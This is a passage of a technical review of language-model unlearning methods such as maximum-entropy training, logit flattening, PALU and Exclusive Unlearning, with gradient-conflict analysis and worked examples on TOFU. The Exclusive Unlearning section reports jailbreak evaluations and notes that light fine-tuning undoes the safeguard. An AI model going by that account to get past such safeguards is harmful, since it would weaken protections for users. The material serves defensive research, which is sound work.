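Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.168. The gradient for the first token's logit is 0.97 × (−0.030 + 0.168), or 0.133, and the gradient for each of the others is 0.01 × (−4.605 + 0.168), or −0.044. A training step therefore lowers the first logit and raises the other three.

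In the next table, the first token's probability varies and the other three tokens share the rest equally. We assume the first token is also the one GA is meant to suppress.

| Probability of the old token | GA gradient | ME gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.133 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.409 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 (uniform) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.035 |

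The ME gradient shrinks toward zero when the model is certain and when its prediction is uniform. As the model moves from certainty toward a uniform prediction, the ME gradient is at first larger than the GA gradient, then shrinks as the GA gradient approaches its maximum. The last row shows the main difference, which is that once the old token has become less likely than chance, GA keeps lowering its probability while the ME loss raises it.

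A larger vocabulary increases the gradient. With 32,000 tokens and the leftover probability again shared equally, the gradient at a probability of 0.97 is about 0.40. In a real model, a few plausible alternatives hold most of the leftover probability, so the gradient is probably lower.

### Question tokens and unlearning strength

Most earlier methods apply the forget loss only to the answer. Yuan and colleagues apply the ME loss to the question as well, so the model also becomes uncertain about how a forget-set question continues. When they left the questions out of the loss, retain-set performance on TOFU became less stable.

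This result is slightly odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. Forget and retain questions often start with the same words, so one might expect flattening predictions after "What is the" to cause more interference. Flattening predictions on the question may give the model an earlier signal that a forgotten author is coming up. To check this, an experiment would have to compare flattening on the first words of the question with flattening on the author's name.

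The weight α on the forget loss needed little tuning. Forget efficacy improved as α rose to 0.1 and then levelled off, while model utility barely changed, except for a slight drop on forget01 at very high values. Training for longer after forget efficacy had levelled off didn't harm utility either. Both results fit a loss whose effect on the model weakens once predictions are uniform.

Yuan and colleagues still varied α by setting, using 0.1 for the standard TOFU tasks, 0.5 for unlearning real people and 1.0 for repeated deletion requests. At 0.1, ME training combined high forget efficacy with good model utility on all three TOFU tasks.

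### Flattening the logits directly

A drawback of the fading gradient is that progress slows as predictions approach uniformity. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) criticizes entropy-based losses in general for this and proposes a loss that works directly on the logits.

The entropy-based loss they criticise is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which amounts to swapping P and U in the ME loss's KL divergence. Its gradient with respect to logit j is p_j − 1/K. In the four-token example, the top token's gradient is 0.72 instead of 0.133, and it stays large when the model is certain. Near uniformity, however, both losses have almost the same tiny gradient, roughly 1/K times the logit's distance from the mean logit.

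Their replacement, the logit-margin flattening loss, takes the difference between the highest logit and the mean of all the logits, squares it, and averages the result over the answer's tokens:

margin *m* = max(z) − mean(z), with loss m² at each position

The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal, which makes the prediction uniform. The gradient is 2m(1 − 1/K) for the top token and −2m/K for every other token. For the four-token example, the logits could be 4.57, 0, 0 and 0. The margin m is then 3.43 and the loss is 11.8. The gradient is 5.15 for the top token and −1.72 for each of the others.

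The loss keeps a nonzero gradient near uniformity, as Entesari and colleagues say, but like the gradients of the entropy-based losses, it goes to zero as the margin does. Its advantage is that it doesn't divide the top token's gradient by the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens and a margin of 0.1, that gradient is 0.2, compared with about 0.000003 for either entropy-based loss. The drawback is that the new loss pushes hardest when the model is most confident, which is usually at the start of training.

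The margin also limits how likely any single token can be. If it is at most δ, Entesari and colleagues prove that:

highest probability ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−δK/(K − 1)))

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a margin of 5 guarantees that no token has a probability above about 0.005. With a margin of 10, the limit is 0.41, which is too weak to be very useful. GA and NPO give no such guarantee, because lowering the old answer's probability doesn't prevent another token from becoming highly probable.

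PDU combines the loss with a hard limit on how far the retain loss may rise. On forget10, it had the highest forget success on all four models tested, from 0.74 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.96 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Forget success combines low probability and low ROUGE on the old answers with a favourable truth ratio. Models trained only on the retain set scored about 0.69, so PDU suppressed the old answers more than never training on them would.

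PDU's results were less convincing on news articles from MUSE, a benchmark built from real text. With Llama-2-7B, ROUGE on the articles the model should retain fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of the methods compared. With the 13-billion-parameter version, ROUGE rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45. These comparisons test the loss and the retention limit together, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from flattening the predictions.

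### Flattening only a few tokens

The ME loss flattens the model's predictions at every position in a forget example, even though much of that text is harmless. In a TOFU answer such as "is noted for shaping film literary genre", only a few words are specific to the author. Zhai and colleagues estimate that sensitive tokens make up 25% to 28% of the forget answers. Some answers contain none because they already state that there is no public information.

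Their method, PALU, treats the tokens of an answer in three ways:

1. It flattens predictions for the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase.
2. It keeps predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's, using KL divergence.
3. It applies no loss to the remaining tokens of a sensitive phrase.

A language model marks the sensitive phrases. Zhai and colleagues checked these annotations by hand, found more than 98% correct, and fixed the rest.

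PALU also restricts which logits it changes. At each chosen position, it takes the 5,000 tokens that the original model ranked highest and pulls their logits toward a common value *c*:

loss = (1/5,000) × Σ (z_i − c)², summed over those tokens

The best choice for *c* was the mean of all the current model's logits. Flattening the leading candidates prevents the old answer's probability from shifting to a synonym, while the loss doesn't target the other logits. However, flattening only these candidates doesn't necessarily produce high entropy over the whole vocabulary. A token ranked just below the top 5,000 may have a logit above the mean, which would make it more likely than any of the flattened candidates.

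Zhai and colleagues tested the choice of positions on forget05 with Llama-2-7B:

| Positions flattened | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Three random tokens | 0.11 | 0.603 |
| All tokens | 0.63 | 0.609 |
| First three tokens of each sensitive phrase | 0.71 | 0.624 |

Starting at the right place clearly matters, but it is less certain that three tokens are enough. On Llama-2-13B, flattening predictions for the first three tokens gave a forget quality of 0.50, compared with 0.58 for either the first five or all of them, and utility was nearly the same in all three cases. Most sensitive names and terms in TOFU are two to six tokens long, so three tokens cover a good part of them. For a longer phrase, a prompt that supplies the first three tokens might still elicit the rest, since training never directly targets it.

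The number of logits flattened had a larger effect. Flattening only the top one reduced model utility to about 0.0001. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to probability moving to synonyms, but that would explain poor forgetting better than the loss of utility on other questions. Results levelled off at around 5,000 logits. Flattening the entire vocabulary made forgetting slightly worse on the 13-billion-parameter model, with a forget quality of 0.39 instead of 0.50.

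Part of PALU's appeal is that it requires less computation, since its forget loss involves fewer positions and fewer logits. The reduction is probably smaller than this suggests, because the model still computes every logit and the KL term compares whole distributions for the ordinary words, which make up most of the answer. Faster convergence may matter more. PALU's forget quality levelled off by the fifth pass through the data, while NPO needed nearly twice as many passes.

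On forget05, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.71 with Llama-2-7B and 0.92 with Llama-3.1-8B, and its utility was within 0.02 of that of a model trained only on the retain set. In the same comparison, PDU's forget quality was much lower, at 0.002 with Llama-2-7B and 0.52 with Llama-3.1-8B. PDU's lower scores may not reflect a failure to forget, because forget quality also falls when a method makes the old answers far less likely than a retrained model would.

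### Flattening everything outside one domain

PALU flattens predictions as narrowly as possible. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) do the opposite in *Exclusive Unlearning*, flattening predictions on everything except a chosen domain. They want to build specialised models, such as a medical assistant, that can't help with harmful requests. Listing every kind of harmful request is impractical, so they specify what the model should keep and use no forget set.

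The text to forget comes from the model itself. Over 10,000 training steps, the method samples four texts at a time and pushes the model's predictions on them toward uniform, while ordinary fine-tuning maintains performance on medical instructions:

L = λ × average of log p(x) over the model's own text + (1 − λ) × L_retain

The first term looks like the GA loss, but it has a different effect because the text is drawn from the current model. If training only applied GA to tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, the gradients would average to zero. The full derivative of the objective also accounts for the change in what the model samples, which multiplies each gradient by the sampled token's log-probability. For a single prediction, the average is then p_j(log p_j + H), which is the ME gradient. The two methods have the same objective but apply it to different text.

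Near-uniform predictions would produce nonsense, so Sasaki and colleagues add a check outside the model. If the predictions for an input are close enough to uniform, the system returns the fixed sentence "I can't answer the instruction." The user sees a refusal, even though the model was never trained to refuse.

They tested the medical version on harmful questions and on the same kinds of questions wrapped in 20 types of jailbreak prompt, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. The comparison method applied GA to 40,000 harmful examples, with the same medical retain data. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

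| Training | Accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions | Successful jailbreaks, first set | Successful jailbreaks, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Medical fine-tuning only | 38.2% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| GA on harmful examples | 39.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 36.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The pattern held for all four models tested, and no more than 0.3% of jailbreaks succeeded on any of them after Exclusive Unlearning. The models also kept most of their medical ability. The largest drop in multiple-choice accuracy was about three percentage points, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5 rated the free-form medical answers about as highly as those from models given only medical fine-tuning.

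Sasaki and colleagues examined the models' internal representations to see why GA let more jailbreaks through. The jailbreak wording moved harmful questions closer to ordinary, harmless inputs, which GA had not targeted. Exclusive Unlearning had flattened the model's predictions there too, so the shift helped jailbreaks less. Harmful requests phrased as medical questions may be a harder test. Some general questions about health and biology survived the flattening because they resembled the medical data, and these requests might survive for the same reason.

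Text generated by the model itself produced better forgetting than passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The length of the generated user messages mattered more than the length of the replies, which suggests that covering many kinds of input is the important part.

Performance fell severely outside the chosen domain. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 71% to 0.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and from 44% to 23% on MMLU, a four-option test covering many academic subjects. The MMLU score was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that these losses make the method unsuitable for a general-purpose assistant.

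The flattening was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning one of the unlearned models on 400 ordinary instruction examples raised the attack success rate to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that training had suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

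## Why each objective pulls against retention in a different way

Unlearning damages retained knowledge when a weight change that lowers the forget loss also raises the retain loss. Let g_F be the gradient of the forget loss and g_R the gradient of the retain loss, each with one entry per weight. A small step of size η against g_F changes the retain loss by roughly

change in retain loss ≈ −η × (g_F · g_R)

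The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step lowers the forget loss but raises the retain loss, which is called a gradient conflict. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

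Most methods train on both losses together, so the step follows α·g_F + g_R:

change in retain loss ≈ −η × (α × g_F · g_R + ‖g_R‖²)

Here ‖g_R‖², the squared length of the retain gradient, measures how much retain training by itself reduces the retain loss. The retain loss rises only if the conflict, multiplied by α, is larger than this reduction. Lowering α therefore makes a conflict less damaging but can't remove it. At the start of unlearning, the model already fits the retain data well, so its retain gradient is short and retain training does little to offset a conflict.

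### The least harm a forgetting step can do

Some of this damage is avoidable, and Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much in *How Hard Can It Be?*. They look for the single small step, of length at most R, that raises the prediction loss on the forget set by at least Q while doing the least harm to the retain loss. Their signs are the reverse of those above because they raise the forget loss, as gradient ascent (GA) does. They define κ as the dot product of the two prediction-loss gradients, so a positive κ means conflict.

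They prove that, for gradients of fixed length, the least possible cost to retention never falls as κ rises. The formula is easier to read in terms of the cosine *c* between the gradients and the required share of forgetting *q*, where *q* = 1 is the most that any step of length R could achieve:

least change in retain loss = R × ‖g_R‖ × ( q·c − √(1 − q²) × √(1 − c²) )

This holds when *c* is above −q. When *c* is lower, ordinary training on the retain set already causes enough forgetting. Harm becomes unavoidable when *q* exceeds √(1 − c²), which makes the expression in brackets positive. Chen and colleagues express the same boundary as a threshold on κ.

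| Cosine between the two prediction-loss gradients | Largest share of forgetting without harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

A pure GA step has *q* = 1, so it raises the retain loss at any positive cosine. A step that produces half the maximum forgetting can avoid this until the cosine reaches 0.87. A moderate conflict therefore slows harmless forgetting but does not rule it out. The argument uses only the two gradients, so it also applies to refusal training and maximum-entropy (ME) training, with −(g_F · g_R) in place of κ.

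In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) reach the same limit by considering only steps at right angles to the retain gradient. They show that the best such step achieves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the maximum forgetting.

Chen and colleagues tested their measure on the image dataset CIFAR-10 by making the forget set gradually more like the retain set. They started with images from one class and replaced a growing share with random images from all the classes. The estimated κ rose with that share (correlation 0.99), though they tested only five mixtures. Every unlearning method they tried did worse as the two sets became more alike. κ also rose during a run, so a conflict can be mild at the start and severe later.

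This analysis applies to one small step. Over a whole run, steps that are harmless to first order can still ruin a model, because each can raise the retain loss slightly through curvature and because the retain gradient is only an estimate from a small batch of examples. Cai and colleagues tested forgetting steps at right angles to the retain gradient, without any retain training. On TOFU, the score for removing memorised answers reached 0.98, but the utility score fell to zero.

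### Similar contexts and competing tokens

The size of a conflict depends on how similar the model finds two questions and on what each loss does to the next-token scores. At the output layer, these separate neatly. Just before this layer, the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The layer multiplies *h* by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

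z = W·h

If *d* is the gradient of a loss with respect to the logits, its gradient with respect to the weight in row *j* and column *k* of W is d_j × h_k. The dot product of the forget and retain gradients is then

g_F · g_R = Σ_j Σ_k (d_F,j × h_F,k) × (d_R,j × h_R,k) = (h_F · h_R) × (d_F · d_R)

h_F · h_R measures how similar the two contexts are to the model. It is large when the model represents them similarly, as is likely for two questions about invented authors, and near zero when the representations are quite different. At the start of training, it is the same for every unlearning method. The methods differ in d_F · d_R, which compares the changes that the two losses make to the logits. For a whole batch, the dot product is the sum of such terms over every pair of a forget position and a retain position.

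The similarity term helps explain why most of the damage appears in the neighbour set. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to refuse the 40 questions of forget01, using GD as the retain loss, ROUGE dropped to 0.47 on the retain set, which has the most similar questions, but was still 0.87 on questions about real authors and world facts. With the 200 questions of forget05, refusals spread to nearly every question, and ROUGE fell to about 0.01 or less on all three sets.

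Refusal may spread widely partly because of where it begins. The model predicts its first answer token from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the chat format is the same for every question. These hidden states may be more alike than the questions are.

### A worked example with four tokens

This example uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens: A begins the forget-set answer, B begins a different answer, I begins a refusal, and O is any other token. The model gives the first token of its own answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Let h_F · h_R = 1, so the dot product of the logit gradients equals the dot product of the full output-layer gradients.

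From the formulas for each loss, the logit gradients are:

| Loss | A | B | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA on A | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ME | 0.133 | −0.044 | −0.044 | −0.044 |
| Refusal | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Retain loss, if the retain answer starts with A | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Retain loss, if the retain answer starts with B | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. Multiplying each forget row by a retain row gives the conflict:

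| Forget loss | Dot product, retain answer A | Cosine, retain answer A | Dot product, retain answer B | Cosine, retain answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | −0.0012 | −1.00 | +0.0004 | +0.33 |
| ME | −0.0053 | −1.00 | +0.0018 | +0.33 |
| Refusal | −0.0388 | −0.81 | −0.0004 | −0.01 |

These cosines compare only the logit gradients. If the two hidden states point in somewhat different directions, the cosines of the full gradients are closer to zero.

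Forget and retain answers often start with the same token because many TOFU answers repeat part of the question. Answers about different authors can begin with "The", for example. On such a token, GA and ME training directly reverse retain training. The refusal gradient has a less negative cosine with the retain gradient because much of it goes into raising the refusal's probability, but its dot product with the retain gradient is 32 times that of GA.

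That difference in size matters when the two losses are added together. With retain answer A, the squared length of the retain gradient is 0.0012. At equal weight, GA exactly cancels retain training. ME training with α = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues use on TOFU, cancels less than half of it. The refusal loss outweighs retain training by a factor of 32. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Yuan and colleagues use, rescale each weight's update, so the step need not be 32 times larger. But they do this after the gradients are added, so the refusal gradient still dominates the direction.

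The positive cosines for retain answer B depend on the small vocabulary. Lowering A's logit raises the other three, including B's, which happens to be correct for the retain question. With K tokens in the vocabulary and the leftover probability shared equally, the cosine is 1/(K − 1), which is 0.33 for four tokens and 0.00003 for 32,000. In a realistic vocabulary, forgetting one answer would therefore barely help a different one at the output layer.

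### How the conflicts change during training

GA and ME training start with the same cosines, but the strength of their push against retention diverges later. Suppose the probability of the correct token A on the retain question has already fallen to 0.50, and the other three tokens share the rest. If GA has lowered A to 0.01 on the forget question, the dot product is −0.66. If ME training has lowered A to 0.28 on the forget question, close to the uniform value of 0.25, the dot product is only −0.02. The cosine is still −1 in both cases, so both methods directly oppose retention, but ME training's push has nearly vanished while GA's has grown almost to full strength.

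With refusal training, the trouble can build up before the retain loss reacts much. Take a retain question whose answer starts with B at 0.97, and suppose that training on forget questions gradually raises the refusal's logit here too:

| Rise in the refusal's logit | Probability of B | Probability of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

A rise of 2 hardly affects B, and the model would still answer correctly, but after a rise of 5 it would refuse. The near-zero cosine at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of over-refusal.

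Once refusals have leaked, the conflict is much clearer. Suppose the retain question now has probabilities of 0.50 for its correct token A and 0.48 for the refusal, while the forget question has 0.30 for A and 0.68 for the refusal. B and O have 0.01 each in both cases. The logit gradients are:

- refusal loss on the forget question: 0.30, 0.01, −0.32, 0.01
- retain loss on the retain question: −0.50, 0.01, 0.48, 0.01

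Their dot product is −0.30 and their cosine is about −1. The refusal loss raises I and lowers A, and the retain loss does the reverse.

Refusal training now conflicts even with a retain answer that starts with a different token. If the retain question has probability 0.50 on B instead of A, the cosine is about −0.51, compared with −0.01 at the start, because the two questions share the same refusal even though their answers differ. The main difference between the objectives at the output layer is that GA and ME training conflict with retention mostly where answers share tokens, whereas refusal training introduces a shared token that can displace any answer.

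### Why the ordinary retain loss lets refusals through

Yuan and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the fact that ordinary retain training (GD) raises the probability of the recorded answer on retain questions but has no term that directly lowers the probability of a refusal. GD therefore protects the original answer, which is mainly what untargeted methods put at risk, but refusal training adds a competing answer. In their refusal-training run on forget05, ROUGE on the retain set fell almost in step with ROUGE on the forget set.

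Ordinary retain training does oppose refusals at the first position. Probabilities there add up to one, so a model that keeps its first answer token at 0.99 can give a refusal at most 0.01. However, the average probability of the answer's tokens can stay high while the model refuses.

As in forget answers, one unlikely first token barely lowers the average token probability. If a retain answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and refusal training lowers the first to 0.05, the model will refuse, but the average will still be 0.94.

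The same imbalance can weaken retain training. Language-model libraries normally average cross-entropy over tokens, so the first token of a 20-token answer has a weight of 1/20 in that answer's loss. Refusals are shorter, so their first token has more weight. In the leaked example with retain answer A, the conflict is 0.30 and the squared length of the retain gradient is 0.48, so retain training would outweigh refusal training if both first tokens had equal weight. With an eight-token refusal and a 20-token answer, the weighted values are 0.30/8 = 0.038 and 0.48/20 = 0.024, so refusal training outweighs retain training and the leak continues.

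Limited retain data may make this worse. Under TOFU's limit on retain examples, five passes through forget05 include at most 1,000 of the 3,800 question-answer pairs the model should keep. The rest are protected only if retain training generalizes to them from similar questions, as refusal training does.

The experiments show different kinds of damage. This table gives ROUGE and the average probability of the true answer's tokens on questions the models should still answer. Yuan and colleagues used GD as the retain loss in every case.

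| Forget loss | TOFU forget05: ROUGE | TOFU forget05: probability | Real people: ROUGE | Real people: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| GA | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| ME | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

On forget05, refusal training and GA both reduced ROUGE to almost zero, but for different reasons. After refusal training, the model refused to answer but had largely kept the answers. The average probability was still 0.74, and the output was varied, with a token entropy of 0.95. After GA, the probability had fallen to 0.0004 and the token entropy to 0.009, so the model had lost the answers and was repeating tokens.

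In the tests on real people, the neighbour questions had a ROUGE of 0.78 and an average probability of 0.34 before unlearning. Refusal training cut ROUGE to nearly zero and left the average probability slightly higher than before. Retain training had kept most of each answer likely, but it had not got the model to begin the answer.

GA did the opposite on those questions, keeping most of the right wording while the average probability fell by more than four-fifths. NPO also kept much of the right wording, but only 13% of its outputs implied the correct answer, down from 63% before unlearning.

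ME training did best on both sets, but the average probability on real people still fell from 0.34 to 0.21, a milder version of the damage from GA. This is roughly what the example would suggest for a loss that opposes retention in the same direction as GA but fades.

### Measured gradients

Direct measurements support the analysis of GA. Cai and colleagues measured the cosine between the forget and retain gradients, using ordinary prediction loss for both, and found it positive in every setting. GA increases the forget loss by following its gradient upward, so a positive cosine means it conflicts with retention. The cosine was low when an image classifier had to forget one whole class and high when it had to forget randomly chosen images. It was also high on TOFU, which makes sense because the forgotten authors are similar to the retained ones.

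Chen and colleagues measured gradient dot products for Llama-2-7B on a variant of TOFU. The average was 0.00040 with ordinary retain data and 0.00061 when that data included paraphrases of the forget set. The conflict therefore exists even without paraphrases and grows when the retain data is more similar to the forget set. These values also depend on the lengths of the gradients, so they aren't enough to determine the angle between them. The conflict didn't make harm inevitable, since GA combined with GD improved both the forget loss and the retain loss in this experiment, as did a version of Chen and colleagues' own method.

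A different forget loss can produce a much weaker conflict. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perpendicular forget and retain gradients on MUSE and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Its method moves the model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge away from their original positions, instead of training on a replacement answer or on next-token probabilities. It also filters out parts of the update that would disturb retained knowledge. The small conflict is therefore partly due to the method's design, and is weak evidence of how strongly refusal or ME training would conflict with retention on the same data.

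Cai and Chen's measurements concern raising the prediction error on old answers, so they don't show how refusal training compares with ME training. The ranking of those two methods rests on their outputs and on reasoning from their losses. A useful experiment would track both objectives on the same TOFU model and measure the first answer token separately from the rest. If the account above is right, the conflict from refusal training should concentrate on the first token and grow as refusals spread to retained questions, while the conflict from ME training should shrink as its predictions flatten.

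### Which words in an answer conflict

Ordinary words in a forget answer are one likely source of conflict. One TOFU answer describes an author's parents as "distinguished, with her father working as a civil engineer". The information to remove is "civil engineer", but words such as "with" and "as" also appear in many retain answers, so they resemble retain answer A in the example, where the conflict is strongest.

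Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use the conflict itself to tell these words apart. For any set S of tokens in the forget answers, they define the retain conflict as

C(S) = minimum over all weights of [ (retain loss − its minimum) + Σ over S of (token's forget loss − its minimum) ]

The conflict C(S) of a set of tokens S is zero if a single model could forget every token in S perfectly without doing worse on the retain set. Low-conflict tokens are specific to the information being removed, while high-conflict tokens are structural, meaning that forgetting them would damage ordinary language.

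Calculating C separately for every token would require training a new model each time. Yüce and colleagues instead choose the tokens and the model's weights together, with a fixed limit on the number of tokens. Suppose one group of tokens has a total conflict of at most ε, and every token outside it has a conflict of at least ε + δ, for some positive δ. They prove that if the limit is no larger than the group, the best joint solution selects only tokens from the group. If the limit equals the group's size, the solution selects the whole group.

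The assumption behind this proof is stronger than it may seem. A large enough model could learn to avoid "The" after one particular question and keep using it everywhere else, so even a structural token could have a conflict close to zero. Conflict is defined using the best model that could exist, but training updates shared weights in small steps, and those steps may be the main reason structural tokens interfere with retention.

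The method uses a small linear scorer to give each token a weight between zero and one based on its hidden state. Every weight starts at one half, and training alternates between updating the scorer and updating the model. On TOFU and RWKU, Yüce and colleagues found that the learned weights matched the words carrying the unwanted information better than earlier automatic methods did. Adding the weights also improved the balance between forgetting and retention for four forget losses, including DPO and NPO. These results are good evidence that the conflict carries information about individual words, even if the assumption in the proof doesn't hold exactly.

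But selecting the right words isn't enough. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) separated the words in the forget answers into unwanted words and general words. One method was to ask ChatGPT. Another was to hide each word and count it as general if a smaller language model could guess it from the rest of the sentence.

On forget05, standard NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%, to about 0.20. The prediction loss on the general words also rose, even though training no longer targeted them.

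The output layer alone doesn't account for this, because two different tokens barely conflict there in a large vocabulary. Deeper layers can connect them. Consider a linear layer just below the output, with input *u*. The dot product of its gradients is

(u_F · u_R) × (Wᵀd_F · Wᵀd_R)

Here Wᵀd mixes the tokens' output vectors (the rows of W), weighting each by its token's logit gradient, so tokens with similar vectors partly count as the same token. In the four-token example, suppose all the vectors have length one, A's and B's have a cosine of 0.5, and all other pairs are at right angles. The logit part of GA's dot product with retain answer B then changes from +0.0004 to −0.0001. With a large vocabulary, the cosine corresponding to this dot product would be about −0.5.

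Suppressing "civil engineer" for one author could make "architect" less likely for another if the model represents the two occupations similarly. The model may also get worse at predicting general words in the same sentence, because neighbouring positions share much of their context. Zhou and colleagues reduced the damage by adding ordinary training on the general words. At a similar level of forgetting, utility still declined, but much more slowly. The model's predictions on the retain set also remained far from the original's, so protecting the general words in the forget answers did not fully protect other knowledge.

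## Losses and update rules that protect what should be kept

Refusal training and maximum-entropy (ME) training damage retained knowledge in different ways, so they need different protection. The ordinary retain loss (GD) is fairly effective at limiting how much ME training flattens the model's output distribution on retained data, but after refusal training the model still refuses questions it should answer. Researchers have tried to improve retention by changing the retain loss, the rule that combines the forget and retain gradients, or the training data.

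### A retain loss that lowers refusals

Yuan and colleagues designed the answer preservation (AP) loss for refusal training. It takes a retain question *x*, its original answer *y* and a randomly drawn refusal *r*, and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

L_AP = −(1/β) × average of log σ( −β · log[ p(r | x) / p(y | x) ] )

This resembles DPO with the roles reversed, since the original answer is now the preferred reply and the refusal the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it needs no frozen copy of the original model. The full objective simply adds the AP loss to the IDK loss. The gradient of the AP loss is:

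average of W × gradient of [ log p(r | x) − log p(y | x) ], where W = 1 / (1 + (p(y | x) / p(r | x))^β)

Training steps in the opposite direction, so it lowers the refusal's probability and raises the answer's. W sets the strength of both changes. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues use, it grows as refusals leak onto retain questions:

| How many times likelier the answer is than the refusal | That ratio to the power 0.1 | W |
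|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 1 (equally likely) | 1 | 0.50 |

The ratio starts out very large because any particular refusal is an extremely unlikely reply to a question the model can answer. If the ratio falls from 10¹⁰ to 1, the push becomes 5.5 times stronger. Most of that increase happens while the answer is still more than 1,000 times as likely as the refusal. By the time the ratio reaches 1,000, W is already two-thirds of the value it has when the two are equally likely.

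The AP loss also acts on the first token of the reply, where refusals begin. The predicted probabilities cancel out of the gradient there, leaving +W on the logit of the refusal's first token, −W on the logit of the answer's first token and zero on all the others. In the earlier four-token example, where the retain answer starts with B at a probability of 0.97, GD's gradient on the refusal's logit was only 0.01, while the AP gradient is 0.09 if W is 0.09. AP uses the probability of the whole reply, so a long answer doesn't dilute the first token's contribution as it would if the loss were averaged over tokens.

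This increases the gradient conflict. In the same example, the logit gradient of the refusal loss has a cosine of −0.01 with that of GD and −0.51 with that of the AP loss. The conflict is useful here because the retain loss opposes refusals from the start of training, not only after they have spread.

The experiments support this design. On forget05, replacing GD with the AP loss raised ROUGE on the retain set from 0.01 to 0.76, while ROUGE on the forget set rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. The AP loss also preserved utility when Yuan and colleagues combined it with DPO, although that combination produced less forgetting.

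The AP loss still depends on broad enough retain data, and its main weakness appears when there is little left to retain. Yuan and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors at a time until only 10% remained. Answers about the remaining authors held up, but answers about real authors and world facts got much worse in the last few rounds. They suspect that with so few retain questions, training easily makes the recorded answers far more likely than refusals, so W shrinks and the loss does little to stop refusals from spreading to questions outside the retain set. Topping up the retain set to 2,000 examples from Alpaca, an unrelated instruction dataset, largely prevented the decline.

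### Why ME training can use the ordinary retain loss

ME training doesn't promote a replacement answer, so GD doesn't have to suppress a refusal. It only has to raise the probabilities of the original answer's tokens, which ME training lowers by flattening the model's output distribution.

GD also penalizes flattening more than a leaked refusal. The earlier retain answer of 20 tokens, each at probability 0.99, has an average cross-entropy of 0.01. A refusal that cuts the first token to 0.05 raises the average to 0.16. Flattening that lowers every token to 0.50 raises it to 0.69, even though the model might still give the right answer. The ME gradient shrinks as forget predictions approach uniformity, which makes it easier for GD to repair the damage.

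The KL retain loss works less well here. When Yuan and colleagues used it with ME training instead of GD, forget efficacy rose slightly but model utility fell by between 0.09 and 0.22 on the three TOFU tasks. They don't explain the drop, but one possible cause is the direction of their divergence. If *p* is the current prediction and *q* the original one, the gradient of the KL loss is:

∂L_KL/∂z_j = p_j × ( log(p_j / q_j) − KL(p‖q) )

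The factor p_j makes this gradient small for a token that has become very unlikely. The next table assumes a vocabulary of four tokens, with an original probability of 0.97 for the correct token and 0.01 for each of the others. A negative gradient means that training raises the token's logit.

| Current probability of the right token | GD gradient | KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (unchanged) | −0.03 | 0 |
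| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.08 |

KL resists moderate drift more strongly than GD does, but it does almost nothing to restore a retain prediction that has already collapsed. If ME training accidentally flattens the model's predictions on a retain question, they could therefore stay flat. A simpler explanation is that GD keeps training the model on the recorded answers, which several of the utility scores reward. Both effects may contribute.

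### A limit on the retain loss

Entesari and colleagues object to adding the two losses together at all. The model already fits the retain data well when unlearning starts, so lowering the retain loss further is unnecessary. It can also cause overfitting and get in the way of forgetting. They set a limit instead:

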